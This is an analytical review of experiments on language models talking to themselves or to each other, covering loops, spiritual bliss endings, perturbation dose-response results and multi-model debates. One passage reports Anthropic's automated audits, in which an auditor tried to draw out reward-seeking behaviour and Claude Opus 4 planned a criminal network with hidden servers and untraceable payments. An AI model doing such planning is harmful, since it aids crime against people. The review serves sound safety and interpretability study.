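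None of these conversations received new input. Only the training differed, and it affected how soon the model got stuck and what it got stuck on. During later training, the model's conversations became more varied and then less varied again. With five runs per checkpoint, small differences between neighbouring stages could be chance, but a change from exact loops to a developing story is less likely to be.

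According to the survey, long self-dialogues may push a model away from the kind of text it saw in chat training, until it behaves like a base model again. This explanation fits the repetitive strings from the earliest checkpoints, but it fits the loops at step 6,000 less well, because those consisted of polite assistant paragraphs, which come from chat training.

A reader tried to rank the models by compressing their transcript files. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio of original to compressed size suggests a repetitive conversation. Most of the leading commercial models had ratios between 9 and 13. Llama 3.3 70B reached 34, and Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee, reached 57. Conversations between two different models had ratios of only 3 to 4, and another reader took this to mean they were the richest.

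These ratios require considerable caution because the files may contain different numbers of runs. A file with five conversations repeats the same system prompt and formatting five times, which raises its ratio even if each conversation is varied. The ratios are also unstable, ranging from 17 to 54 across four files labeled as the same OLMo checkpoint. A file from Llama 3.3 8B barely compressed, more likely because it is nearly empty than because the conversation is unusually original.

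### How the endings changed from one Claude model to the next

Anthropic made a much larger comparison for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. It ran 200 self-dialogues of 30 turns for each model. The seed prompts were different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The results for three of the models show how far both the subject and the ending moved:

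| Model | Most common subject | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% of conversations |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The exchange as a performance, 46% | Single emoji sent back and forth, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

Consciousness was the main subject of 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but of fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of the conversations between instances of Claude Haiku 4.5 were mainly about the conversation itself. Spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

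The apparent decline of consciousness as a subject depends partly on how topics were labeled. In an opening message that Anthropic presents as typical of Mythos Preview, one instance asks the other what its experience is like right now and requests an unrehearsed answer. That counts as uncertainty in the comparison, but another researcher could easily have labeled it consciousness. The changes in how conversations ended are more convincing, because a page of cosmic affirmations is easy to tell apart from a single emoji.

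In some conversations, the instances began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but they drifted away from it within a few turns. In one Mythos Preview run, they wrote a sonnet about uncertainty and then tried to say goodbye. One instance said it would let the next symbol be the last word, but the other thanked it and replied, and the excerpt ends with a turtle emoji. Anthropic describes a "lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective" across its models. This is a narrower diagnosis than a lack of information, because a model might know plenty and still have no reason to prefer one subject over another.

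The most common ending for Mythos Preview also suggests that the script is at fault as well as the model. In more than half of the conversations, the instances ended up returning repeatedly to their inability to conclude, and the script did prevent them from concluding. Some of this would probably disappear if they could end the conversation, as Opus 4 did after about seven turns when Anthropic allowed it.

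### A conversation that changed direction by itself

*Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* describes a run in which the conversation changed direction without outside input, which would be unexpected if a closed conversation could only rework its own contents. Two instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were told in a system prompt that they were talking to another AI system and could discuss whatever interested them, and the opening message was a single dot.

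For seven messages, the instances discussed what it is like to be a language model, much as other Claude models do. They noticed each other's habits, such as ending every message with a question, and then caught themselves doing it again. In the eighth message, one instance wrote that the exchange had become "almost too comfortable" and proposed writing a story together instead.

In the story, two damaged minds, Marigold and Lens, exchange messages through an abandoned computer protocol and slowly discover that the system is digesting them. Partway through, one instance introduced a third voice, explaining that otherwise the characters would stay uncertain forever. The models appear to have supplied this interruption themselves, without any outside text.

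The story changed the form of the conversation and delayed its ending, but the conversation still converged. The instance that proposed the story said it would still be "obviously about us", and it was about two artificial minds who wonder what they have lost and whether they will survive. After about six messages of fiction, the instances thanked each other, agreed to rest, and went back to exchanging dots.

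Sotala (2025) generated the eighth message twice more, and both times the instances again went on to make up a piece of fiction together. All three versions share the same first seven messages, which already contained suggestions about building a world or surprising each other. The extra versions therefore show that this particular conversation was ready to turn towards fiction, but not how often Sonnet 4.5 does this from a fresh start. When Sotala shared the post in October 2025, he said only that the model will "sometimes" notice that it is becoming repetitive.

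Readers offered several explanations. The most plausible is that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to work on long tasks by itself, where a model has to give up on an approach that isn't working. That habit could carry over to conversation. Another is that the model had learned to treat its context window as limited and avoid wasting it on repetition. Nobody in the discussion tested either idea, and the reasoning the model wrote before its messages did not settle the question.

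A model can also notice a loop without getting out of it. In the MATS survey, a Claude Sonnet instance warned Grok that they were "iterating on our own outputs" and losing the noise that leads to anything new, which is almost exactly the explanation for convergence in this literature. The instance proposed ending the conversation, and Grok agreed in the same ceremonial style as before. They finished by sending each other a wave emoji between two black squares.

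### What closed runs can and cannot settle

None of the open conversations received outside text, so the differences between OLMo checkpoints, and between Claude models, must come from something else, such as training, the memory rule, how the script picks each token, or chance.

The OLMo checkpoints are the strongest evidence that training matters, because they belong to the same family and ran under the same conditions. Successive Claude models may differ in size, data and much else, so the cause of their changes is harder to identify. Even with OLMo, it isn't clear which part of the training mattered. The preference data may have rewarded variety, or only penalised the empty politeness that filled the loops.

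However, a lack of input could still be necessary for convergence, even though it can't explain differences between conversations that all lack it. Training might determine how quickly a closed conversation narrows and where it goes, while a steady supply of new text might have kept all of them from narrowing. Only runs with added text can test this.

Closed runs can test whether a lack of input is enough by itself to make conversations converge. Within 25 or 30 turns, it often isn't. Fifteen of the 50 conversations between base models never looped, and one OLMo conversation was still making progress on the Fermi paradox (why we see no signs of alien civilisations) when it reached its turn limit. If these conversations would have converged eventually, *T(0)*, the time to convergence without input, ranges from two turns to some unknown number above 30, and the explanation doesn't account for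 that range.

In a test of added text, a paragraph inserted at turn 20 would arrive long after some OLMo checkpoints had entered a loop, while others might not be in a loop at all. Runs with added text can therefore be compared fairly only with closed runs of the same model that have reached the same point.

Such runs also give a rough idea of how often conversations end differently for no particular reason. In Anthropic's comparison, 57% of the Opus 4.6 conversations ended in single emoji and 43% did not. If someone picked two of them at random, the chance that one ended in emoji and the other didn't would be

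2 × 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.49

So about half of all pairs would disagree with nothing added to either conversation. The true rate without additions is probably lower, because the wording of the seed prompt varied between runs. Also, two runs that share their first 20 turns should have more in common than two that share only an invitation to talk.

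## How much inserted text is needed, and how long its effect lasts

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) first measured how often runs end differently by chance, called the control floor. Kaplanski then varied the amount and kind of inserted text, and how much of the history the model received. The preprint, dated 30 April 2026, covers 37 experiments with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

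In the main experiment, a single model repeatedly extended a text that a script fed back to it, so most of these loops are not conversations. Kaplanski also ran loops with two speakers, which are much closer to self-dialogue, but their results are harder to interpret.

### How the loops worked

Kaplanski compared three memory rules:

- **Append.** The script adds each output to the end of the text so far. The model's instruction is to continue the text naturally.
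- **Replace.** The script keeps only the latest output. In one version the model paraphrases it, and in another the model summarises it in a sentence and returns the opposite.
- **Dialog.** The script keeps a transcript with speaker labels. One instance plays a curious person who asks short follow-up questions, and the other answers in two or three sentences.

Most runs with inserted text lasted 30 steps, numbered 0 to 29. At step 15, the script replaced the model's output with the chosen text. In the dialog loop, this text replaced the user's turn, so the assistant had to answer it.

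Some of the inserted text was unrelated to the run, either encyclopedia-style paragraphs on another subject or random English words. The rest was fitting text, which the same model had written near the end of another run that began from a different kind of starting text. Kaplanski calls this text "adversarial", although it is only a plausible continuation of that other run.

The model wrote the fitting text itself, so the text contains nothing that the model could not have produced. If fitting text redirects a loop, the model already had enough information to leave that loop.

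Kaplanski turned the last 4,000 characters of each run, about six or seven steps, into an embedding, then used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the embeddings into 12 clusters. Two runs counted as ending differently if their embeddings fell into different clusters.

### Measuring the control floor

The main experiment used the append loop, with 50 starting texts and four runs without an injection for each. Kaplanski compared these control runs with each other and found that 34.7% of pairs with the same starting text ended in different clusters. That is the control floor. The other two measures build on it:

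*raw switching = share of injected runs that end in a different cluster from their control*

*net switching = raw switching − control floor*

With 400 tokens of fitting text, raw switching was 67%, but net switching was only 32 percentage points after subtracting the floor. Without a floor, an experimenter might conclude that the text had redirected two thirds of the runs.

But net switching is not the share of runs that the text redirected either, because some redirected runs would have differed from their control anyway. Suppose the text redirects a share *m* of the runs, these always end in a different cluster from their control, and the rest behave like ordinary controls. Then

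*raw = m + (1 − m) × floor*

With a raw rate of 0.67 and a floor of 0.347, *m* is about 0.49, so a net effect of 32 points is compatible with the text having redirected about half of the runs. Kaplanski's threshold of 50 net points is very demanding because it would require a raw switching rate of about 85%.

Kaplanski estimates that the floor is between 31.0% and 38.6%, based on 600 ordered pairs of control runs. This counts every pair twice, since comparing A with B gives the same result as comparing B with A. With 300 distinct pairs, the range is about 29–40%, and the true uncertainty is greater because each run appears in several pairs.

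### What 40 tokens can do

The following results are for fitting text in append loops that kept only the latest 12,000 characters, with 200 runs at each length.

| Inserted tokens | Raw switching | Net switching (points) | Moved at once and ended in the same new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
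| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

The raw switching rate reached 50% at about 40 tokens of inserted text, or roughly two sentences. Estimates of this length from three statistical methods were 36, 41 and 52 tokens. The last estimate had a range of 8.5 to 242 tokens because the starting texts belonged to only five families, which responded very differently. In a smaller experiment with ten runs per family at each length, the switching rate for philosophical texts rose from 10% at 20 tokens to 90% at 200, then fell to 50% at 400. For emotional texts, it never exceeded 40%.

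About 35% of runs would have differed from their control anyway, so inserting 40 tokens raised that share by only about 15 percentage points. The effect of inserting 20 tokens could easily have been due to chance.

Kaplanski uses two measures of persistent escape, both stricter than raw switching. Each requires a run to change cluster when text is injected. The strict measure also requires the run to end in that new cluster, while the looser one requires only that it end outside its old cluster. The preprint discloses that Kaplanski added the looser measure after seeing some of the results.

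At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. Of these, 32 ended in the new cluster, 24 ended in a third cluster, and 13 returned to the old one. The strict measure counts only the 32, or 16% of all runs, and the looser one also counts the 24, for 28%. Kaplanski reports about 36% for the looser measure, which doesn't fit these counts because only 34.5% of the runs changed cluster at all. Both 28% and 36% are well below half.

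However, these measures probably miss some runs that the inserted text redirected. In append loops, the text's effect tended to build over several steps. A run that drifted away at step 18 and never returned would not count as a persistent escape under either definition.

The strict measure also has no single correct rate, because it depends heavily on how the algorithm draws the clusters. With four clusters instead of 12, it fell from 16% to 10% at 400 tokens. With HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without a preset number, it rose to 39.5%. Using only the latest output instead of the last 4,000 characters gave 27%. Persistence stayed below 50% in all these versions.

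### Does a shorter memory undo the injection?

Kaplanski then repeated the append experiment with the full history. The limit was 200,000 characters, far more than a 30-step run could fill. Each length up to 400 tokens had 200 runs, and each greater length had 100.

| Inserted tokens | Changed cluster at the injection | Strict persistence | Looser persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 18% | 31% |
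| 400 | 68% | 29% | 53% |
| 600 | 85% | 37% | 69% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 51% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 32% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 41% | 78% |

By the looser measure, the escape rate passed 50% near 400 tokens and levelled off at around 75–80% by 1,500. Kaplanski concludes that memory largely determines whether a change lasts, because a 12,000-character window drops the inserted text after 10 to 15 steps and the loop then drifts back towards its usual ending.

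The idea is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the numbers at the lengths that Kaplanski tested with the short window. Suppose the loop has been continuing a sentimental story, and the script inserts 400 tokens from another run that had turned into a technical tutorial. By step 15, the story is about 10,000 characters long. The tutorial adds about 1,600. Each later step adds about 600, so 13 further outputs add 7,800 before the model writes the final one. At that point, the model receives roughly the following:

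| Characters from | 12,000-character window | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| The story before the injection | 2,600 | 10,000 |
| The inserted tutorial | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Outputs after the injection | 7,800 | 7,800 |

The short window has removed most of the old story but none of the tutorial. If anything, this should make it harder for the loop to return to the story.

Kaplanski's results at 400 tokens don't show more returns with the short window either. The full-history counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

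| Runs, out of 200 | 12,000-character window | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Changed cluster at the injection | 69 | 136 |
| Ended in the new cluster | 32 | 58 |
| Ended in another cluster | 24 | 48 |
| Returned to the old cluster | 13 | 30 |

Among the runs that changed cluster, 19% returned with the short window and 22% with the full history, so the memory rule made almost no difference to how many stayed away. The two sets differed much more in how many runs changed cluster at the injection. The short window can't have caused that difference, because the text had not yet reached 12,000 characters. A more likely reason is that Kaplanski clustered the two sets of runs separately and the boundaries fell in different places.

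No runs combined longer injections with the short window, so the rise to 75–80% could come entirely from the greater amount of inserted text.

At these lengths, the injection also changes the cluster almost automatically. Kaplanski's measure covers the last 4,000 characters, and 1,500 tokens of inserted text take up about 6,000, so the embedding at step 15 describes only the inserted text. The looser measure then mostly records whether a run ended in a different cluster from its cluster at step 14. Some runs with no inserted text would do that too. The 35% floor doesn't show how often, because it compares the endings of two separate runs, not a single run at steps 14 and 29.

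### Removing the text on purpose

Some smaller experiments test the effect of forgetting more directly. In these, the script placed the inserted text in front of the history for one step, kept the model's own output from that step, and then removed the inserted text. Kaplanski used 50 runs per condition to compare this with the usual method, in which the inserted text replaces the model's output.

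| Loop | Tokens | Text replaces the output | Text shown once, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summary and opposite | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Replace, summary and opposite | 200 | 92% | 12% |

All of these are raw switching rates. In the append loop, the rate was 36–40% when the model received the text for only one step, about the same as the floor in the main experiment. At 200 tokens, keeping the text in the history raised the rate by 34 points. This is good evidence that text received for only one step has little effect on where an append loop ends, although the smaller experiment may have had a slightly different floor.

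A loop can return after the inserted text disappears because the earlier writing is still there. With the append rule, the model's one output after the inserted text is added to 15 steps of earlier writing. If that output did not change the subject much, the most natural continuation is still the old story.

The paraphrase loop shows the role of memory even more clearly, because the script passes on only the latest output. If the inserted text replaces that output, it becomes the model's entire history. A loop that was paraphrasing a sentence about the US Senate now paraphrases a paragraph about glaciers, and no text about the Senate remains to bring the topic back. Switching rates of 92–98% are therefore little evidence about the model. If the model instead paraphrases the Senate sentence with the glacier paragraph in view for one step, its output will usually still be about the Senate,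 and the glacier paragraph is not passed on to the next step.

The effect of a paragraph inserted into a conversation depends greatly on whether the script keeps it. Under the append rule, the paragraph can keep influencing later messages, whereas under the replace rule it either takes over completely or disappears.

### How the change looked after 50 more steps

To see whether the changes lasted, Kaplanski extended the full-history runs with the longest injections to step 79, 64 steps after the injection. With the original clusters, strict persistence rose between steps 29 and 79 from 51% to 53% for 1,500-token injections, from 31% to 46% for 2,000 tokens, and from 40% to 46% for 3,000 tokens.

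Inserting 2,000 tokens had seemed less effective than inserting 1,500, partly because Kaplanski assigned the new cluster when the embedding covered only the inserted text. When Kaplanski waited three steps before assigning it, the difference shrank by about half.

A change can therefore last long after a single injection, at least when the text is long and stays in the history. How often it lasts is less certain. When Kaplanski redrew the clusters using the extended runs, strict persistence at step 79 was only about 15% for all three lengths. The rise at 2,000 tokens also means that some runs left the inserted text's cluster and later returned, so a run's cluster at one step is not permanent.

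A much shorter addition may also have a lasting effect if it gives the model something to check. *The Mirror Loop*, a forum post about models that repeatedly reflect on their own text, reports that a single calculation, fact check or test at the third step affected the rest of the sequence.

### Unrelated, fitting and repeated text

In a pilot experiment on append loops with 50 runs per condition, 54% of runs changed direction after fitting text was inserted, compared with 24% after an unrelated paragraph and 18% after random words. With unrelated text, the share stayed at 22–26% as the length increased from 20 tokens to 400. These results are evidence against the idea that a loop stays on its course only because nothing interrupts it, since almost any paragraph should then be able to change its direction.

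Those rates are below the 35% floor. Inserting an unrelated paragraph is unlikely to make two runs end more alike, so the pilot probably had a lower floor. A floor measured in one experiment may not apply to another with different runs and clusters. Comparing fitting text with unrelated text is safer, because both come from the same experiment and chance affects them equally.

The instruction to continue naturally may explain part of the difference. If a paragraph about glaciers interrupts a story, the model can return to the story as if after a digression. If the inserted text is the end of another story, the model can plausibly continue that one instead.

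The result also held with gpt-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, though the difference was smaller. Fitting text switched 38% of its runs, unrelated text 22% and random words 18%. Kaplanski did not measure in detail how much text this model needed or how long the effect lasted, and there was no full replication with models from other companies.

The longest injections were 1,500 tokens. A single output was too short to fill that length, so Kaplanski joined outputs from several runs. In a second version, the script repeated one output to reach the same length. By the looser measure, the joined outputs led to lasting escape in 74–79% of runs and the repeated output in 54–58%. Kaplanski suggests that the loop recovers more easily from repeated text.

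Variety therefore seems to matter as well as length. But the strict measure hardly differed between the two versions, at 32–51% for varied text and 32–44% for repeated text. Varied text made runs less likely to return to their old cluster, but not more likely to end in the cluster where the injection had put them. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 50 runs at each length for the repeated text.

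### Loops with two speakers

In the dialog loop, a small amount of unrelated text seemed to be enough. Kaplanski reports raw switching of 62% after five tokens, or about four words. The rate was 70% with 20 tokens, 76% with 80, 66% with 200, and 58% with 400, so it did not rise steadily with the length of the inserted text.

The rates could be high regardless of length because even a short interruption redirects a dialog, or because dialogs usually end differently even without one. Distinguishing these explanations requires a control floor, the rate at which uninterrupted dialogs end differently. Kaplanski gives a 35% floor for the append loop but none for the dialog loop. The pilot tables list 0% for dialogs without an injection, but presumably because each control was compared with itself.

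The dialog floor is probably above 35%. In larger experiments without injections, Kaplanski tried to predict each run's later cluster from its text at step 10. The predictions were right for about 80% of append runs and 60% of dialogs. For new families of starting texts, they were right for 73% of append runs and 34% of dialogs.

An experiment on timing gives a rough upper limit on the floor. Kaplanski inserted 80 unrelated tokens at different points in the dialog, with 50 runs for each point. The switching rate was 72% when the tokens were inserted at step 5, 78% at step 15 and 52% at step 25. If inserted text doesn't make dialogs end more alike, the floor should not be much above 52%, though with so few runs the true rate at step 25 could be anywhere from 38% to 66%. If the floor is near 50%, the 62% rate after inserting five tokens could easily be chance.

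The same experiment does suggest that 80 tokens had some effect. All three injection times have the same floor, so we would not expect chance alone to produce a 26-point gap between steps 15 and 25. Kaplanski interprets the gap as evidence that dialogs become harder to redirect as they continue. That would be the opposite of the simple two-state Markov chain, where a later reset has a larger effect at the end of the run.

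The measurement could also explain this result. Only four turns follow an injection at step 25, and dialog turns are short, so the last 4,000 characters still include much text from before the injection. The embedding could then place the run in its old cluster even if the speakers had already changed the subject.

The kind of inserted text had a less clear effect in dialogs than in append loops. In the pilot, an unrelated paragraph switched 76% of dialogs, text that fit the conversation switched 60%, and random words switched 54%. With gpt-4.1-nano, random words switched more dialogs than the unrelated paragraph did, 94% compared with 80%. Unrelated text may be harder to ignore in a dialog because it arrives as a user's message, which the assistant is instructed to answer.

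Kaplanski also tried 25 longer dialogs in which an explorer kept asking an expert for more detail. Inserting fitting expert text from another subject changed the subject in 64% of them. Kaplanski thinks this format keeps a conversation on its subject more strongly, but the rate is no lower than the 60% for fitting text in the ordinary dialogs.

So inserting a short paragraph halfway through probably changes where some two-speaker loops end. The dialog results are all raw switching, so they don't show how many of these changes would last. One speaker also always asked and the other always answered, so two assistants with an open invitation to talk might respond differently.

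### A different ending can be just as narrow

To interpret the clusters, Kaplanski had a separate model describe representative texts from each. In append loops, the clusters differed mainly in style, such as sentimental narrative, policy discussion, reflective prose or technical tutorial. In dialogs, they differed more in what the speakers were doing, such as coaching, reassuring or recommending.

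A run that moves from sentimental narrative to technical tutorial and stays there counts as a persistent escape under both measures, even if the tutorial is just as repetitive as the story. Such repetition is especially likely after fitting text, because that text comes from the end of another run that had already settled into its own style.

The opposite error is also possible, because neither measure would count a loop as an escape if it covered a dozen subjects after the injection but finished in its original cluster. Testing whether inserted text keeps a conversation varied would require comparing the messages after the injection with each other, for example by the average distance between their embeddings, and doing the same for untouched runs.

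In append loops, some changes of cluster may be small moves within one broad style of writing rather than exits from the run's original basin. When Kaplanski used HDBSCAN on the append loops without injections, it found only one or two large groups, where k-means had produced 12.

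## Giving the models a topic, a task or a different partner

If conversations narrow because the models have too little to talk about, giving them a subject at the start should help. The MATS survey tested this with two instances of GPT-5.2. The opening message told them to talk about climbing, and they still ended up repeating one line to each other.

### From climbing advice to a loop

The conversation began normally. One instance asked what kind of climbing the other did, how well it climbed and what it wanted to improve. The other said it didn't climb but could help with any style, and asked for the same three details. They discussed why a grade at one gym rarely matches the same grade at another, then drafted a short remark explaining this to a stranger. Once one instance judged a version good enough, they sent it back and forth, shortened it to "Grades are local" and "Different gym,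 different scale", and kept repeating those phrases.

By this point the instances had finished the sentence they had chosen to draft. Neither had a reason to start anything else, but the script still required a reply. They could still have discussed other parts of climbing, such as knots, weather or the history of Everest.

A topic, such as "talk about climbing", only limits the subject. The models can run out of things to say about it, drift away from it or get stuck on one part of it. A task, such as "plan a weekend of climbing for two beginners", adds a goal, so a message can bring the models closer to it or fail to, and the work usually has an end. If a script keeps asking for replies once the plan exists, the models are back in an open conversation.

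### Forbidding the usual habits

The survey's author also tried to block GPT-5.2's habit of designing systems. A system prompt listed nine prohibitions, including ones on frameworks, numbered versions, code, decision trees and discussion of how AI systems think, and told the instances to talk the way a person would. The seed prompt gave them complete freedom.

The two instances began by discussing why a full calendar can still leave the days feeling the same. By turn 22, they were effectively using a decision tree, with one instance asking the other to pick two words from a set of options so that the first could return a single ten-minute action. The last turn was a set of rules for writing a rough first paragraph, including which words to avoid and when to save the file and walk away.

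The prohibitions didn't remove the habit. They may have delayed it, but it is hard to know by how much without knowing the turn at which it appeared in unrestricted runs.

The author then combined the same prohibitions with an instruction to talk about climbing, and got similar results in three runs. The instances stayed on the subject and became very technical. They discussed how a foot stops carrying weight before it visibly slips, and why twisting the hips makes some holds easier to use. The published excerpts show no loop. The author thought the instances diagnosed a fall in the late messages with the same step-by-step precision that GPT-5.2 uses to design protocols.

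This comparison is rather loose, since a good climbing coach would also explain a fall as a chain of causes. Someone who didn't know the model's habits might see nothing wrong with these conversations. Combining the topic with the prohibitions seems to have worked better than using either alone, perhaps because it discouraged the instances from drafting scripts, which is how the earlier loop began. But the survey shows only one run of each simpler version, and even if none of the three combined runs looped, the true rate of looping could be as high as about 63%.

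### Twenty topics and seven models

Ko and Geiping tested topics on a much larger scale. Their 20 subjects ranged from the death penalty and free college to Pokémon Go and New Year's resolutions. Each debate opened with a neutral statement about the subject. One speaker's system prompt contained a viewpoint in favour, with reasons, and the other's contained one against.

Seven models debated both themselves (self-play) and other models (mixed play). An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in self-play, and for 10 turns instead of 20 because of the cost. Ko and Geiping count 17 mixed pairs, but they include Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 twice, once in each order, so only 16 pairs are distinct.

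They measured the debates in three ways:

- **Position.** They subtracted the topic's average from each message's 384-number embedding. The last message was the endpoint.
- **Behaviour.** A judge model scored traits such as agreement, flattery and commentary on the conversation itself.
- **Stance.** After every turn, each model answered a questionnaire about how far it agreed with statements on the topic.

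Ko and Geiping conclude that where a conversation settles depends more on the model than on the topic. Part of their evidence is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points with the same label lie close together and far from the rest. The conversations' endpoints scored 0.066 when labelled by model and −0.032 when labelled by topic.

Both scores are close to zero, so even the grouping by model is weak. The comparison also favours the model, because subtracting each topic's average removes much of what makes a message about zoos different from one about corporate tax. A safer reading is that, once subject matter is set aside, the model explains more of how a debate ends than the topic does.

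The conversations did not converge on one topic either. Between the first turn and the last, the spread of a model's messages across topics fell for three models and grew for the other five. It fell most for Gemini Flash, to 60% of its starting value, and rose to 2.6 times its starting value for Claude Opus 4.5.

The transcripts show the model's influence more clearly. When GPT-4.1 nano debated phones in schools, it settled into near-identical paraphrases of one template about responsible citizenship. In a debate about violent video games, NVIDIA's Nemotron ended up repeating slogans word for word. Ko and Geiping selected these transcripts, so the examples can't show how common such endings are. But they resemble the climbing run, in which GPT-5.2 followed its own routine using vocabulary from the topic.

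Some conversations repeated wording without becoming more similar in meaning. On a scale where 1 means the same words in the same order, the overlap between consecutive messages reached 0.67–0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models but about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell, and the conversations kept moving away from their opening topic. A study that counted only repeated words would therefore find more convergence than one that compared meanings.

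### Does a different partner bring new material?

A second model has different training, so it might contribute facts and objections that the first would not have. Ko and Geiping's judge measured this directly by dividing the argument in each message among eight types, one of which was new counter-evidence (new facts or examples against the previous claim).

| Model | Share of new counter-evidence, turns 1–3 | Share, turns 18–20 | Effect on its partners, compared with their self-play |
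|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 0.3% | −2.1 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.6% | 0.5% | −1.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 14.3% | 1.3% | −1.5 points |
| Grok 4.1 | 24.2% | 8.4% | +3.7 points |
| Nemotron | 10.8% | 0.9% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen 3.5 | 18.7% | 0.8% | +1.7 points |

For five of the six models, new counter-evidence had almost disappeared by the end. Grok and Qwen led their partners to offer more of it than they offered in self-play, while the other four led their partners to offer slightly less.

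These models surely knew more facts about the death penalty than a 20-turn debate could use, so their growing agreement explains the decline better than a shortage of facts does. The average agreement score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, even though the system prompts had put the speakers on opposite sides. The judge also found more messages that extended an earlier claim, so new supporting points may have replaced some of the objections.

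Conversations can converge even when the models keep disagreeing. Grok kept a strongly supportive stance throughout, yet in some debates its messages became similar to its opponent's while their stances stayed apart. This counts against the idea that conversations converge only because the speakers run out of things to dispute.

To see whether partners moved towards each other, Ko and Geiping compared their final messages with the endings of each model's own self-play on the same topic:

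*contraction = 1 − (distance between the two mixed endings ÷ distance between the two self-play endings)*

On average, paired models ended 23.6% closer together than they did in self-play, so most of the distance between them remained. The distance shrank by 68% for the most closely related pair, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and didn't shrink at all for Grok and Gemini Flash. Some of the average effect may come from sharing a conversation, because two speakers discussing the same point will write similar messages, whereas the self-play endings come from separate debates.

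The researchers also scored how far each model moved from its own self-play ending (0) toward its partner's (1). Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Nano's score is weak evidence that it is especially easy to influence, because its only partner was GPT-4o mini.

Scores in the middle of the range are also hard to interpret, because the endings rarely lay near the line. Grok scored 0.52, but its mixed endings were 0.89 of the line's length away from the line. If its mixed endings, its own usual endings and its partners' usual endings formed an equilateral triangle, those figures would be 0.5 and 0.87. So Grok's mixed endings were about as far from its own usual endings as from its partners', and ordinary variation between conversations could produce much of that pattern. Differences between models are more informative, and Haiku's low score suggests that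 its partners changed it less.

The clearest evidence that models influence their partners comes from their behaviour. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and the share of its partners' arguments made up of such comments was 15 percentage points higher than when those partners talked to themselves. In a debate about banning phones, Haiku asked whether the speakers had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini praised the insight and began analysing the conversation too, and the discussion became steadily more abstract. The new input Gemini received from Haiku was a habit rather than a fact about phones.

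Partners can pass flattery to each other in the same way. GPT-4o mini and Gemini started by discussing school uniforms and ended up thanking each other for their inspiring commitment. In the MATS survey, Claude Sonnet asked Grok to describe a colour nobody had seen. Grok named it "synchroil", and together they wrote a covenant and a ritual in its honour. Perhaps neither model would have invented this alone, but they still ended with identical messages.

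A different partner can still add some variety. Claude's consecutive messages differed more in meaning in mixed debates than in self-play. But the partner's contributions don't stay independent for long, because each new message responds to a conversation that both models have shaped.

### Why some task runs still reached spiritual bliss

Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4 reach spiritual bliss in about 13% of runs with a task or role. Those runs were automated audits, in which a Claude-based agent played a human user and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so they differed from the open-ended runs in several ways besides the task.

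| | Open-ended runs | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Two instances of Opus 4 | Opus 4 and an auditor posing as a human |
| Starting point | A prompt such as "You have complete freedom" | One of 207 instructions, usually to investigate a particular behaviour |
| Length | 30 turns | Usually 32 turns, with some runs of 100 |
| Result | Most turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by turn 30 | About 13% entered spiritual bliss within 50 turns |

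The auditor had its own goal and could rewind the conversation to try a different approach. It could also write Opus 4's system prompt, write the start of Opus 4's replies and make up tool results. The auditor was most often a model without the usual safety training, so it was more likely to introduce harmful material. All of this could keep a conversation away from cosmic unity, so the lower rate doesn't isolate the effect of having a task.

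The audits also included some conversations without much of a task. A few instructions only told the two models to talk freely as AI systems, and others restricted Opus 4 to meaningless symbols. Anthropic doesn't specify which conversations the 13% covers, so conversations like these could account for some of it.

But they can't account for all of it. In an example that Anthropic calls representative, the conversation drifted away from a detailed task that was there from the start. The auditor was trying to make Opus 4 pursue rewards in dangerous ways, and early on Opus 4 was planning a criminal network with hidden servers and untraceable payments. By the middle, it was explaining that the system had only wanted to help them grow beyond the need for control. Near the end, it wrote about a gateless gate and a pathless path.

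Longer runs suggest that tasks may mostly delay the spiritual bliss state. If the chance of entering it were the same at every turn, the share of conversations that had entered it would rise from 13% by turn 50 to about 24% by turn 100. Anthropic gives no percentage for its 100-turn audits, but says they generally led to surprising behaviour related to spirituality and gratitude. "Generally" seems to mean more than a quarter, although behaviour related to gratitude is a broader category than spiritual bliss.

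### Bounded requests and the assistant's character

Some tasks may keep a model closer to its usual assistant behavior than others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a way to measure this inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, when it answered as its usual assistant character and when it played many other characters. They subtracted the average for the other characters from the average for the assistant to get a direction, the assistant axis, along which they could track the model during a conversation.

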